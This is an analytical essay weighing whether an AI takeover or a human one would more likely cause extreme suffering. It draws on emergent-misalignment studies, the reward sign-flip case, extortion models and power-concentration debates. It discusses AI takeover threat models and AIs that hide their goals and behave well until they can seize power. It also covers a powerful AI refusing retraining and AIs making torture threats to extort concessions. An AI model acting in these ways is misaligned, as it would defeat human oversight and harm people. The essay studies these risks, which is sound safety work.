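The best reason to expect little suffering from an indifferent AI is that suffering is unlikely to arise by accident. A mind in agony is a specific, complicated arrangement of matter, and most arrangements feel nothing. An AI that maximizes paperclips would choose the arrangement that yields the most paperclips, and it would be a strange coincidence if that arrangement also contained a lot of suffering. Yudkowsky used similar reasoning to argue that a misaligned AI would create almost nothing of value, and anyone who accepts that reasoning about happiness has some reason to accept it about suffering too.

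A sadist looks for whatever causes the most suffering and tries to make it worse. According to an essay on near misses on Tomasik's website, Reducing Suffering, incidental suffering would probably be vastly less dense than suffering that an agent optimises for. Suppose an AI's economy contained a millionth as much suffering per unit of computing power as a machine built for torture. A sadistic ruler with the same resources could then match the AI's total by using one millionth of them for torture. The figure of one millionth is invented, but the real difference seems likely to be large.

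However, agents also produce things they never aimed at. Every data centre, for example, gives off waste heat that no technology company wants. The argument from narrowness rules out suffering that arises by chance, but not suffering that is useful for other goals.

### Workers and experiments

An AI with large projects would probably build many smaller agents, such as worker robots or programs that manage factories. Sotala and Gloor point out that pain evolved because it guides behaviour, and suggest that it may be the simplest way to guide behaviour. If pain were also the most efficient way to control the workers, an indifferent AI would use it. Humans evolved empathy partly because they needed one another's cooperation, but an AI with no rivals would not have that reason to care about its workers.

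These workers might feel pain without any pleasure to make up for it. Sotala and Gloor cite a theory by the psychologist Barbara Fredrickson that negative emotions prompt specific responses, such as fleeing, while positive ones encourage play and exploration, which build skills and friendships. A central planner might want its workers to avoid damage but have no need for them to play.

Evolution's use of pain is fairly weak evidence about how an AI would design its workers, because evolution could only modify existing animals, whereas a very capable AI could start from scratch. A warning light can signal that an engine is too hot without hurting anyone. The philosopher David Pearce has proposed minds that run on "gradients of bliss", so that damage would make them less happy but never miserable. An indifferent AI would have no reason to prefer or avoid this design. The number of suffering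 minds it created would depend largely on how simple such a mind can be. The AI might create enormous numbers without noticing if a small program that learns from its errors can suffer, but very few if suffering requires something like a human sense of self.

Experiments are another possible source of extreme suffering. To predict how people behave, an AI might simulate them in enough detail for the simulations to be conscious, put them in distressing situations and delete them afterwards. It might also rerun the evolution of life on Earth to estimate how common alien civilisations are, which would repeat hundreds of millions of years of wild animal suffering. Reducing Suffering notes that a paperclip maximizer would have no inhibition about simulating animals or people in unbearable pain if the results were useful.

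But the AI would learn less each time it repeated an experiment. After a million simulated wars, another would probably teach it very little, and it would gain more by using the computing resources to make paperclips. Experiments might therefore cause more suffering than all of history while using only a tiny share of the AI's resources for a short time. Worker minds are the greater worry because the AI would need them for as long as it had work to do.

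### Threats between powerful agents

An indifferent AI could also have a reason to cause suffering on purpose. If it came into conflict with an agent that cared about suffering, it could try to extort concessions by creating minds in pain or threatening to do so. Sotala and Gloor include this among the ways a superintelligent AI could cause an s-risk.

Suppose the AI can commit itself to carrying out a threat if its target refuses. Let *g* be what it gains if the target gives in, *c* the cost of carrying out the threat, and *q* the probability that the target gives in. The threat pays on average if *qg* is greater than (1 − *q*)*c*, or

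*q* > *c*/(*g* + *c*).

If the AI threatens torture to get 10% of a target's resources, and carrying out the torture would use the equivalent of 0.1%, the threat is worth making as long as at least 1% of such targets give in. Torture would then happen in up to 99% of cases. The AI would have no reason to threaten a target that could prove it would never give in, but the target might have no way to prove this in time.

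Fighting and torture waste resources, so two rational agents can usually find a deal that both prefer. Jesse Clifton's 2020 research agenda for the Center on Long-Term Risk, *Cooperation, Conflict, and Transformative Artificial Intelligence*, discusses why capable AI systems might fail to find one. Each side may have private information and a reason to bluff about it, or neither may be able to make a credible promise. One remedy it covers is a "surrogate goal". Developers would make their AI care as much about some worthless object, such as a piece of metal, as about the things that matter, so that an extortionist would threaten the object instead and would harm nothing of value if the threat failed.

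Threatening to cause suffering works only against someone who cares about suffering. A paperclip maximizer in conflict with a staple maximizer would threaten to destroy staples rather than cause suffering. An indifferent AI that had killed everyone and faced no rivals would have nobody to extort, unless it met a compassionate alien civilisation. The danger from such threats is greatest while power is divided between indifferent agents and agents that care about suffering, including humans and AI systems that share human values. Sotala and Gloor warn that if developers gave an AI the backup goal of reducing suffering, other AIs might create suffering to control it.

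### How these harms differ from torment

The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Beginner's guide to reducing s-risks* separates incidental s-risks, which are unintended consequences of large projects, from agential ones, which involve intentional harm. Threats are intentional, but they resemble incidental s-risks in that the agent would not cause the suffering if it could get what it wanted without it.

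| Source of suffering | Why the agent causes it | When the agent would stop |
|---|---|---|
| Worker minds | Pain makes them more useful | A painless design works as well |
| Experiments | The results are useful | It has learned enough |
| Threats | It wants concessions | The target gives in, or threats no longer pay |
| Deliberate torment | It wants the suffering | It changes its mind or loses power |

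A small change in costs could end the first three, and altruists with something to trade could pay for it, unless an AI had already killed them or taken everything they owned. Victims would have no reason to prefer an indifferent tormentor to a cruel one if the pain were equally bad and lasted equally long, but the two are likely to differ in how bad the suffering is and how long it lasts. An indifferent agent has no reason to make pain worse than its purpose requires.

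### Near misses and reversed goals

All of this assumes a misaligned AI would be indifferent. Developers are trying to make AI care about people, and they might partly succeed. The result could be a near miss, an AI whose goals are close to human values but wrong in some detail that matters. Reducing Suffering gives the example of an AI that tries to fill the universe with happy minds but slightly misunderstands happiness, and so creates vast numbers of minds with severe depression or anxiety. A paperclip maximizer would not make this mistake, because it would not be trying to create minds.

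An AI could also copy human values accurately, including bad ones. Sotala and Gloor mention that some people in Victorian London opposed anaesthesia during childbirth because it might cause "lascivious" dreams. An AI that gave too much weight to such views might allow a great deal of avoidable pain for the sake of decency.

The risk of a near miss is close to zero if nobody tries to align AI, and zero if alignment succeeds perfectly, so it must peak somewhere in between. Nobody knows which side of the peak current research is on. It is also unclear whether near misses are worse than indifference overall. Reducing Suffering points out that an AI with roughly human values might at least prevent the worst agony, such as that of animals being eaten alive.

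The most extreme near miss is a reversed goal. If *V* measures how good the world is by human standards, an AI that maximises −*V* will make the world as bad as it can. In principle, a single wrong minus sign could cause this. Reducing Suffering compares it to an email from the 2016 American presidential campaign. An aide on Hillary Clinton's team meant to warn a colleague that a message from hackers was "illegitimate", but by his own account he typed "legitimate", and the hackers got in. If he had typed gibberish, his reply would have done no harm.

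*Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler et al., 2019) describes a similar case at OpenAI. Researchers were training a language model to write text that people would rate highly, but a change to their code flipped the sign of the reward, so the model learned to write text that people would rate poorly. Flipping the reward alone would normally have produced nonsense, but the bug also flipped a penalty that kept the text natural, so the model still wrote fluently. Raters had been told to give very low scores to sexually explicit text, and the model learned to write nothing else. The researchers were asleep during training and discovered the problem only after it had finished.

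The case shows that goals can be reversed by accident. This reversed goal was still far from −*V*, because the model produced what the raters had scored lowest, not the worst thing imaginable. A reversed goal leads to extreme suffering only if the original goal contained detailed information about suffering. Sotala and Gloor report that Yudkowsky has therefore proposed that developers never give an AI a complete description of human values. This would be hard to avoid with language models, which learn a good deal about what people dread from human writing.

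Even a very unlikely reversal of an AI's goal could matter. Suppose an indifferent AI would create a millionth of the physically possible suffering as a by-product, while an AI with a reversed goal would create all of it. A reversal with a probability above one in a million would then add more expected suffering than the by-products. Developers can guard against a simple sign error by checking their code and testing the result, but nobody can show that the remaining risk is below one in a million.

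### Language models that act like villains

A language model can also learn to behave maliciously without any reversed sign. In 2025 Betley and colleagues trained GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, on 6,000 programming requests paired with answers that contained security flaws. When they then asked it about unrelated topics, it sometimes praised dictators or recommended crimes. They named this effect emergent misalignment. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026) reports that 20% of the model's answers to eight selected questions were misaligned, but only 6% of its answers to 48 questions that the researchers had registered in advance.

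*Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) reports that the effect did not appear when Betley and colleagues used secure code, or insecure code presented as teaching material. This suggests that the model had learned something about the kind of character who secretly plants security flaws, not just about code. In Nadaf's own tests on a smaller model, however, versions trained on the teaching material gave misaligned answers 4.5% to 8.0% of the time, compared with 1.8% to 5.2% for those trained on plain insecure code.

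Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, produced the same effect at OpenAI by training models on wrong advice about health, law and car maintenance. When asked for quick ways to make money, a model trained on bad car advice suggested robbing a bank and starting a Ponzi scheme. The researchers compared the model's internal activity before and after training and found a pattern they called the "toxic persona", which in ordinary text is most active on quotations from morally questionable characters. Strengthening this pattern made an unaltered model answer like a comically evil character, and weakening it in the misaligned models reduced their misalignment.

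Chen and colleagues, working with the AI company Anthropic, developed a related method in 2025 that they called persona vectors. They recorded a model's internal activity while instructing it to be evil, recorded it again while instructing it to be kind, and subtracted one average from the other:

*v* = (average activity when evil) − (average activity when kind).

Adding a multiple of *v* to the model's activity makes its answers more evil. The researchers found similar directions for flattery and making things up. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) reports that the evil direction breaks down into narrower patterns such as psychological manipulation, insults and conspiracy theories. These are all recognisably human vices, but none is a wish for suffering as an end.

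Marks and colleagues attribute such results to how developers train models. A model first learns to predict text, which requires it to simulate many kinds of people and fictional characters. Further training then selects and refines one character, the helpful Assistant. If developers train the Assistant to sabotage code, the model learns to simulate the sort of character who would do that, and such characters tend to do other bad things. Models can also behave badly without deliberately bad training data. Anthropic says that normally helpful models sometimes adopt "evil alter egos".

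### Later evidence for and against an evil character

Several studies confirm that narrow training can have broad effects. *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) tested three models trained on bad advice about medicine, finance and sports. On 168 questions outside those subjects, between 26.8% and 34.5% of their answers were misaligned. In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) raised misalignment rates in normal models to up to 62% by strengthening a single internal pattern.

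Nadaf looked for such a character in a model before anyone had trained it to misbehave. He found a small set of directions that distinguished a reckless speaker from a cautious one, and blocked them throughout training on bad advice. This reduced the share of misaligned answers from 27.7% to zero. Adding the same directions to the original model produced misalignment in up to 45.4% of answers. But the model trained with the directions blocked also failed to learn the bad advice itself, so the blocking may have prevented it from learning much from that data. Nadaf also tested only one model.

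Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, reject the idea of a general evil persona. They found that the less a question resembled the training data in the original model's internal activity, the less evil the trained model's answer was, with an average correlation of −0.73 across 12 combinations of models and datasets. Models simply told to be evil showed no such consistent pattern. Changing only the format of the training data, for example by rewriting medical advice as code, cut misalignment by about half on average.

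Li and colleagues also found that there may be no single "evil" direction to remove. When they took a direction from a model trained on insecure code and removed it from one trained on bad medical advice, misalignment rose from 4.5% to 15.3%. Vetter and colleagues found that training on documents written by humans did not reliably cause the effect, although training on artificial questions and answers based on the same documents did.

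Both sides could be partly right. A model may imitate villains from the text it has read, but only in situations that resemble its training. That would make it less alarming than a model that was evil in every situation, but harder to detect, since the questions in a safety test might differ too much from the training data to trigger the behavior.

### What cruel text says about goals

A model's cruel text is weak evidence that it wants suffering, since a novelist can also write a convincing torturer without wanting to hurt anyone. Marks and colleagues started a response for Claude Opus 4, one of Anthropic's models, with words about not revealing its secret goal, and the model continued with "making paperclips". They find it extremely implausible that its training had rewarded any such goal, but secretly dangerous AIs in stories often want to make paperclips. A threat to torture humanity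 could likewise imitate fiction, so it would not show that the model wants torture.

The misalignment rates are also a poor measure of cruelty. Wang and colleagues counted answers that promoted illegal or unethical acts as well as those that expressed a wish to harm people, and someone can recommend a Ponzi scheme without wanting anyone to suffer. Further training on just 120 examples of secure code almost eliminated the misalignment, and sadism in people is unlikely to be so easy to remove. However, a more capable AI that had gained power might not let anyone retrain it.

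Whether a model is only playing a villain matters less when its output has real effects, because a model that plays a torturer while operating a prison will hurt people whether or not it wants to. To find out whether an AI system had a stable preference for suffering, researchers could adapt the experiments on sadists. They could give the system a task in which hurting a simulated victim lowered its score, then test whether it still hurt the victim, whether it did so in many different settings, and whether it stopped after learning that the victim felt nothing.

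If their theory is right, Marks and colleagues expect dangerous behaviour to come from familiar traits such as ambition, paranoia and resentment. An AI that plays a human-like character might take revenge on people for mistreating it, which would undermine Davidson's claim that AI lacks the human motive of revenge. Competition during training could also create hostile motives. *Sadism and s-risks from first principles* lists the way developers train AI among the possible sources of sadistic preferences, and cites Althaus and Baumann's suggestion that sadism may have evolved in humans because it was sometimes useful.

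But the character might equally be kind, as developers intend. The theory may also describe future systems less well. Programs that learn chess purely by playing it develop strong goal-directed behaviour without imitating anyone. Marks and colleagues think that much more of this trial-and-error training could give language models goals that belong to no character, though they had not seen their theory become less useful during 2025. An AI with such goals would be closer to the indifferent AI of premise 4.

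### How much of the difference survives

Premise 4 is true of an AI indifferent to human values, but people who lose control of an AI will not get to choose whether it is indifferent. Let *q* now be the probability that an AI in control of the future would cause extreme suffering because it wanted to, whether from a reversed goal or a cruel character. If *p* is the corresponding probability for humans and the outcomes are equally bad, human control adds a risk of *p* − *q*, not *p*. With *p* at one in a thousand and *q* at one in ten thousand, human control still adds nine tenths of the claimed risk. If *q* were two in a thousand, AI control would be more dangerous than human control even on this count.

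Nobody has measured either number, but *q* is probably smaller than *p*. Some humans want others to suffer, and some respondents to the survey about hell said they want it to last forever. The malicious characters in language models are mostly caricatures that appear only in some situations. Developers can test for them and train them away, but nobody can do this to a head of state. However, a company may run millions of copies of one model, so an undetected flaw would be in all of them, whereas a cruel politician usually has colleagues who are not cruel.

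The difference is largest for an AI that learned its goals from tasks unrelated to people. It is smaller for one trained to imitate people and care about them, which is how companies build their assistants today.

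## Weighing human control against AI control

In his article for Forethought, Davidson leans towards thinking that an AI takeover would be less bad than a human one. Sadism and revenge are only part of his argument.

### Davidson's argument

1. By human moral standards, the average future AI will probably behave better than the average person. Evolution rewarded people for being selfish whenever they could get away with it, and everyday life often still does. Developers reward AI for seeming kind and helpful, and they can monitor its behaviour and even its thinking much more closely than society can monitor a person's.
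2. An AI that seizes power is probably worse than the average AI, because the takeover shows that its training went wrong.
3. What went wrong is mainly that the AI did not learn to accept human control. This is only moderate evidence that it also failed to learn good aims.
4. A person who seizes power is probably worse than the average person too. People vary enormously in how moral they are, and those willing to take over are more likely to have dark traits.
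5. People are more likely than AI to do evil things out of sadism or revenge.
6. An AI able to take over the world would have to be extremely capable, so it would be less likely to make disastrous mistakes, such as mishandling a threat from another powerful agent.

Davidson accepts that a ruler who followed an AI's advice could avoid the same mistakes, so AI has an advantage in competence only over rulers who ignore such advice. He also has doubts about how kind future AI will be. Developers may train it mostly on automated tasks, such as writing software, where it is rewarded for getting the work done. Such an AI might care about making progress every minute, or hate seeing a clock that shows it is behind schedule. He thinks it could waste large parts of the future but would still create a lot of value.

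Of Davidson's points, only the one about sadism and revenge is an argument from malevolence. That point would still hold if AI turned out to be indifferent instead of kind, but his overall conclusion might not. When he and two colleagues published *AI-enabled coups*, he repeated that one person taking over the world might be worse than an AI doing so.

### The people and AI systems that would seize power

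Most people would never try to take over the world, so the average person's character is a poor guide to a world ruler's. The same goes for AI. We know much less about what AI will want than about what people want, so an AI that seizes power could be much worse than the average AI. But seizing power probably selects more strongly for bad character among people than among AIs.

To see how these interact, suppose we could score everyone's values on a single scale. The average person scores 0, with a standard deviation of 1. The average AI scores 1, which is better, but with a standard deviation of 3. Suppose also that the 1% of each group most willing to seize power are the ones who do, and let *r* be the correlation between this willingness and bad values. If everything follows bell curves, those who seize power have an average score of

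*m* − 2.67*rs*,

where *m* is the group's average and *s* its standard deviation. With a correlation of 0.5 in both groups, the people who seize power average −1.3 and the AI systems −3.0, so human takeover is better. If the correlation is only 0.2 for AI, the AI systems average −0.6, and AI takeover is better.

A graph in Davidson's article illustrates the first case, but he argues that reality is closer to the second. He says that whether an AI seizes power depends mostly on whether it respects laws and other people's control, and only somewhat on its long-term goals. For example, an AI that wanted to cure every disease might take over because people were getting in its way. His argument is plausible, but nobody has measured either correlation.

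Ranking values on a single scale also obscures the difference between worthless aims and cruel ones. Most of the strange goals an AI might have, such as making paperclips, would leave the future empty. People's values vary less, but some people want others to suffer. So the average AI that seizes power could have worse values than the average human who does, and still be less likely to torture anyone.

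### Objections to preferring the AI

Some participants in the LessWrong discussion of Davidson's post thought human takeover would be better than AI takeover on average, across all the ways each might go. One came to this view, with significant uncertainty, from reading Davidson's own arguments.

Much of the disagreement was about how hard it is to give AI good values. One participant thought Davidson was right only if this is easy, and expected it to become harder as developers trained AI more on results. Another argued that good behaviour in training reveals almost nothing about a very capable AI's goals. Whatever its goals, the AI would behave well until it had a chance to take over, because bad behaviour would be punished. If so, an AI that seized power would probably do nothing of value.

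That would undermine the case for AI being kind but not the point about sadism, since an AI with random goals is unlikely to want anyone to suffer. However, the same participant thought goals exactly opposite to human values were about as likely as goals that matched them. On that view, any small chance that an AI takeover goes well comes with a similar chance that it goes as badly as possible.

Another objection is that an AI is much more likely to kill everyone, because almost no competent person wants humanity to go extinct. One participant replied that nobody has ever had enough power to test this, and suggested that Hitler might have killed more than 95% of humanity if he could have replaced people with whatever he preferred. The objector answered that, beyond their physical needs, people mostly want things that require other people to exist, such as being loved or having everyone cower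 before them.

This makes extinction less likely under a human ruler, but it doesn't make suffering less likely. *A question I was thinking about the other evening*, a post about whom to trust with the future, describes a similar trade-off. According to the post, AI is likely to kill everyone but would otherwise probably provide a nice future, while powerful humans are less likely to kill everyone but too often comfortable with a future that is a paradise only for the ruler.

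A dictator's cruelty might also be mostly local. One participant in the LessWrong discussion argued that power-seeking people rarely have strong preferences about other galaxies. On this view, the places a dictator sees would be bad, those he could easily communicate with would be somewhat better, and most of the universe would be pretty good. Another participant replied that many people have ugly beliefs about how everyone ought to live, and that a real power-seeker would send out self-replicating machines to collect the resources of distant galaxies rather than leave them to others.

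The first view fits a sadist who wants to watch his victims, but not a believer who wants every sinner punished. If the dictator took the distant galaxies only to store energy, they would be empty, which is no worse than what a paperclip maximizer would do with them.

### One ruler

The argument from malevolence is strongest when a single person rules, because nobody can stop him if he turns out to be cruel. Seth Herd argues in *Extreme concentration of power over ASI has non-obvious advantages* that one person with an obedient superintelligent AI would probably produce a good future, partly because he expects secure rulers to become kinder. He still puts the chance that a truly horrible person gains control and causes an s-risk at 1% to 10% for the people most likely to get that power. He says his uncertainty is large, and the range is a guess not based on data.

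Herd's optimism rests on the idea that such a ruler could be generous while giving up almost nothing. A commenter on *Alignment to Evil* made the same point, writing that even a tiny interest in other people's well-being could produce huge amounts of it if the ruler only had to ask his AI. Another replied that the same was true of a tiny interest in their suffering. The second commenter also doubted that empathy would outweigh sadism in anyone who had more of it, since people can feel great empathy for their own group and enjoy the pain of outsiders. If that is right, the outcome would depend on whom the ruler considered an outsider.

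### A small group

A small group could be much safer than one ruler or much more dangerous, depending on how it makes decisions. Suppose again that ten people share control of AI, each with an independent 5% chance of being malevolent. If every decision needs six votes, the chance that malevolent people have enough votes is about one in 360,000. But if one malevolent member could always get rid of the other nine, the chance of malevolent rule would be 40%, eight times as high as with a single ruler chosen the same way.

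Herd prefers a small cooperative group to one ruler for the first reason. He says that if the members could gain nothing by fighting each other, roughly averaging their wishes would remove most of the risk of horrible values. But people who seize power together may have chosen each other for their ruthlessness, which would make their characters far from independent.

If the ten divided the world among themselves, voting would not protect people from the ruler of their own part. On average, malevolent rulers would still control 5% of the world, the same as with one ruler, but they would be much less likely to control all of it. Rivalry between the rulers could make things worse. In *How risky would it be to make powerful AI obey one or a few people?*, a debate with Herd, a writer called cousin_it argues that rulers who used resources to help ordinary people would have fewer left for competing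 with the others, so the rulers who cared least would win.

### Broad power-sharing

If power were spread among many people, a sadist would have to overcome or escape everyone else before he could torment millions. Herd and cousin_it disagree about whether this arrangement could last if everyone had very powerful AI. Herd fears that somebody would use it to invent a devastating weapon, and that preventing this would require surveillance so complete that whoever ran it would effectively rule the world. In cousin_it's view, defences would improve along with weapons, so if one person's AI designed a virus, another's could find the cure.

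Herd may be right about the danger of weapons that kill millions, but causing extreme suffering would require a cruel person to keep his victims captive while powerful neighbours tried to free them. He might succeed if he hid conscious digital minds on a private computer, or if most people shared his hatred of the victims. Sharing power broadly therefore makes extreme suffering less likely, but it cannot protect a minority that nearly everyone wants to punish.

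### Buying off a malevolent minority

Where malevolent people hold only part of the power, others could try to offer them something in return for not torturing anyone. Moorhouse and MacAskill (2025) discuss such bargains, which they call moral trade, in *Convergence and Compromise*. In one example, Annie cares about recycling and Bob cares about litter, so Bob agrees to recycle if Annie stops littering. They think future gains from moral trade could be enormous, especially if superintelligent AI could make unbreakable contracts.

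Whether this would work on sadists depends on what else they want. Suppose they hold a share *m* of all resources and would spend it all on cruelty. Suppose also that they value one unit spent on cruelty as much as *k* units spent on anything else. They will give up cruelty only if the deal leaves them with at least *km* of the world's resources for other purposes. Nobody can offer them more than everything, so a deal is possible only if

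*k* ≤ 1/*m*.

Suppose sadists would give up cruelty only if they ended up with *k* times their current resources. If they hold 1% of all resources and *k* is 11, the others must give them another 10% of the total. That is expensive, but many people would pay it to prevent torture on a vast scale. If *k* is above 100, no payment is large enough. If the sadists hold 10%, that limit falls to 10. Most real sadists would probably spend only a little on cruelty, so they would accept less to give it up. Someone who wanted nothing but suffering would refuse any offer, and many fanatics might too.

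Paying sadists also gives other people a reason to pretend to be sadists. Moorhouse and MacAskill describe a version of this, where Alice does not care about animals but threatens to mistreat a great many of them unless Bob, who does care, gives her what she wants. Even if she never carries out the threat, Bob may end up worse off than if he had never met her. Compassionate people are especially easy to exploit this way because they may be unwilling to make threats of their own.

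The obvious alternative is to ban torture. Enforcers would not have to work out whether Alice is bluffing, but they would have to inspect everyone's territory. Moorhouse and MacAskill are not confident that a legal system that reliably prevented such threats would be stable and acceptable to all sides. According to a Forethought summary of their argument, the future could even end up worse than nothing if threats are not prevented.

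Neither bargaining nor a ban is likely to restrain a single ruler, because he already owns everything others could offer him and nobody can enforce a law against him.

### How small the risk must be

The earlier comparison of human and AI control can be turned into a threshold for *p*, the probability of extreme suffering under human control. Let a good human future be worth *V*, an empty AI future 0 and a future of extreme suffering −*D*. Let *q* be the probability of extreme suffering under AI control, now including suffering from threats and by-products of the AI's work. Human control is better when

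(1 − *p*)*V* − *pD* > −*qD*,

which is the same as

*p* < (*V* + *qD*)/(*V* + *D*).

The table gives the highest value of *p* at which human control is at least as good as AI control.

| How bad extreme suffering is | If *q* is 0 | If *q* is 0.5% |
|---|---|---|
| As bad as a good future is good (*D* = *V*) | 50% | about 50% |
| 100 times as bad (*D* = 100*V*) | about 1% | about 1.5% |
| 10,000 times as bad (*D* = 10,000*V*) | 0.01% | 0.51% |

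The threshold approaches *q* as *D* grows. For someone who thinks extreme suffering is overwhelmingly bad, the choice therefore depends only on whether humans or AI are more likely to cause it. A small risk from AI barely changes the threshold if *D* equals *V*, but raises it about fifty-fold if *D* is 10,000 times *V*.

Herd's estimate of 1% to 10% for a single ruler is far below the 50% threshold. But if extreme suffering is 100 times as bad as a good future is good, and AI would never cause any, the threshold drops and nearly all of his range is above it. An empty AI future would then be better than the rule of one person. Herd does not draw this conclusion, and he was mainly comparing one ruler with many.

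The model also assumes that an AI would create nothing of value. If the AI's future were instead half as good as a good human one, which is closer to what Davidson expects, the 1% threshold would fall to about 0.5%. If an AI takeover killed everyone alive, and those deaths were a loss as large as *V*, the threshold would rise from 1% to about 2%.

Sharing power more broadly could change the result. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose 20% of human-directed futures have a single ruler and a 5% risk of extreme suffering, while the rest have shared power and a 0.1% risk. The overall risk is then 1.08%, slightly above the 1% threshold. Halving the share of futures with a single ruler would reduce it to 0.59%. Someone who had preferred the empty AI future would then prefer human control, even though individual rulers would be as dangerous as before.

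### What different moral views imply

On suffering-focused views, preventing extreme suffering matters much more than creating happiness, so *D* is enormous. Supporters argue that a person in agony gains nothing from strangers' happiness, and that hardly anyone would accept a year of torture in return for many pleasant years. Critics object that such views could imply that an empty universe is better than one with trillions of happy people and a few victims. Some suffering-focused people accept this implication, while others give happiness enough weight to avoid it.

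Symmetric views give equal amounts of happiness and suffering equal weight, but *D* can still differ from *V*. *D* could be larger if pain takes fewer resources to produce than happiness, or if a cruel ruler made suffering as intense as possible while people in the good future led fairly ordinary lives. It could also be much smaller. If a ruler used a thousandth of his resources for torture and the rest to make people happy, a symmetric view could count his future as almost as good as one without torture. Someone who gave suffering 10,000 times as much weight as happiness would value the same future at about −9*V*.

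Human-centred views give special weight to people alive today, to humanity's survival or to recognisably human values. Someone with such a view may think that killing everyone is a terrible wrong whatever happens afterwards. Moorhouse calls one version "humanity forever" in the *Better Futures discussion thread with Fin Moorhouse*. On this view, a future run by AI might seem empty of what we care about, even if nothing in it was morally offensive. This makes AI control look worse, but it need not favour a cruel human ruler, since someone who cares especially about people has strong reason to oppose their torture. Critics also doubt that a species' survival is good in itself if its members live in agony.

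Some people reject the assumption that an AI future would be empty. Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, asked whether it would be so bad if AI killed and replaced us. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares quote him in *Why don’t you care about the values of any entities other than humans?*, on the website for their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They say they care about every kind of mind, but they expect an AI that took over soon to fill the galaxies with things that feel nothing. AI control could be worth far more than 0 if Sutton's optimism is right, but if Yudkowsky and Soares are right, it would be worth roughly nothing even to someone with no preference for humans.

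Counting all minds can also make human control look worse. Bentham's Bulldog (2026) argues in *Mitigating Extinction Risk Isn't The Only Reason to Work on AI* that more of the future's expected value is at risk from moral errors than from extinction. People might spread wild animals to other planets, where most would die young and painfully, or treat digital minds as they now treat farm animals. If such suffering outweighed the good in human futures, *V* would be negative, and AI control could be better even if no cruel person ever gained power.

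### Constraining people instead of preferring AI

The best outcomes in the model also come from humans, since an indifferent AI would build *V* only by accident. The risk from a few dangerous people is therefore a reason to limit what anyone can do alone before considering giving up human control.

Yudkowsky and Soares reject the choice between handing the future to AI and locking in today's human values. They want humanity to stop building superintelligence for the foreseeable future and look for a better approach. MacAskill suggests in *How to make the future better* that even democracies could become autocratic once they no longer need human workers and soldiers, and that no single country should therefore be allowed to dominate the world. He also proposes treaties, export controls and better security against the theft of AI models.

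A human takeover is harder to judge if it would prevent an even worse AI takeover. A commenter on *AI-enabled coups* supposed that a human takeover would lose 10% of the future's value and an AI takeover nearly all of it. A human takeover that removed the risk from AI would then be good news if that risk was above 10%. But an average loss of 10% allows only a small chance of extreme suffering if *D* is large. If *D* is 100*V*, a 0.1% chance of it would account for the entire 10%.

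It also assumes that a human takeover would make the world safe from AI. One reply argued that a coup would mostly replace futures in which nobody took over, because a plotter has to trust AI to seize power for him, and if it then hands that power over, AI was probably under control already. Another commenter doubted this, because a misaligned AI might leave a human figurehead in place until it no longer needed him. Another reply pointed out that plotters would make AI more dangerous by training it to hide its loyalties from inspectors, or by following plans they did not understand.

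Several measures could reduce both dangers. Inspectors can check whether an AI is loyal to one person and whether it has goals of its own. Strong computer security makes it harder to tamper with a model, and clear rules for military AI reduce the opportunities for either kind of takeover. But some measures involve a trade-off. Putting all advanced AI development into one central project might make AI easier to control but also give whoever ran the project a better chance of seizing power.

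Developers could also build AI that refuses to help with a coup or with torture, whoever gives the order. This would restrain even a ruler whom no other person could stop, but only by giving the AI some power over him. One commenter worried that nobody could correct such an AI's values if they turned out to be wrong. An AI that only refused to carry out a few terrible acts would pose less of this risk than one that decided for itself what was best for everyone.

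## Screening for malevolence

If some people would use complete power to torment others, one precaution is to identify them before they get it. Althaus and Baumann propose developing "manipulation-proof" measures of malevolence, tests that a clever liar could not easily cheat. These tests would be used on heads of government, company leaders and people with influence over advanced AI, including anyone whose feedback developers use to train it. 80,000 Hours mentions that such tests could be used to make "non-malevolence" a condition of holding political office.

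Althaus and Baumann expect the most dangerous people to be charming and self-controlled, with no criminal record and no reason to see a therapist. The Psychopathy Checklist-Revised may rank such people too low, because impulsiveness and reactive anger add to the score. Someone who is cruel and manipulative but not impulsive will score lower than someone who is all three, despite probably being more dangerous. According to *What is malevolence?*, people can manipulate the results of every existing measure, especially if they are intelligent.

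### Questionnaires

Questionnaires rely on candidates' descriptions of themselves, so the easiest way to beat one is to lie. *How much can people fake on the dark triad?* (2022) combined results from experiments on the dark triad (the dark tetrad without sadism) in which researchers told participants to fake their answers. When participants tried to look good, their scores fell by 0.56 standard deviations on primary psychopathy (mainly callousness and manipulation) and by 0.96 on secondary psychopathy (mainly impulsive and antisocial behaviour).

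Suppose an employer sets a threshold that would reject the 3% of people with the highest true scores. If everyone in this group lowered their score by 0.56 standard deviations, only about a quarter would still be rejected. If they lowered it by 0.96, about one in 13 would be. Those reductions are averages for people following an experimenter's instructions, and a practised liar who wanted to be president could probably lower their score by more.

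PsyPost's *People hide psychopathy but highlight narcissism when trying to look good* describes a study in which 104 people in Serbia completed the same questionnaires twice under different instructions. When trying to look good, they concealed psychopathy but displayed narcissism, perhaps because they thought confidence was attractive. Some narcissists might therefore reveal their narcissism when screened. But the result may not apply to would-be dictators, since 87 of the participants were women and nearly all dictators have been men.

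Some questionnaires are designed to make lying harder. The Minnesota Multiphasic Personality Inventory (MMPI), a psychiatric questionnaire, includes items to catch people who claim implausible virtue, such as never getting angry. Others make people choose between two equally flattering statements. But a candidate who has read about these methods can admit to a few small faults on the first kind and, on the second, pick the statement the employer would probably prefer.

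Questionnaires may not measure the right traits even when people answer honestly. *Measuring the dark triad* (2025) found unexpected correlations between items in the two best-known short questionnaires, which casts doubt on whether the items measure the traits they are supposed to. Neither questionnaire covers sadism, the most relevant trait here.

### Former colleagues and background checks

People who have worked with a candidate for years have seen how he behaves outside a test. *The Malevolent Side of Human Nature*, a review of research on the dark triad, recommends asking several kinds of informants instead of relying on self-reports. Across 24 studies that compared self-reports with observers' ratings, the correlation for psychopathy was 0.47. If both follow bell curves, only about 18% of the people in the top 3% on one measure are also in the top 3% on the other, so the two methods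 would mostly identify different people. The correlation doesn't show which method is right.

A clever candidate can charm or bribe the colleagues who rate him, or choose ones who like him. If he is already powerful, they may fear revenge even when the employer promises anonymity. They may also have their own reasons to lie. *Faking good and bad on self-reports versus informant-reports of Dark Triad personality* (Walker and MacCann, 2024) examines faking by informants as well as by the people they rate.

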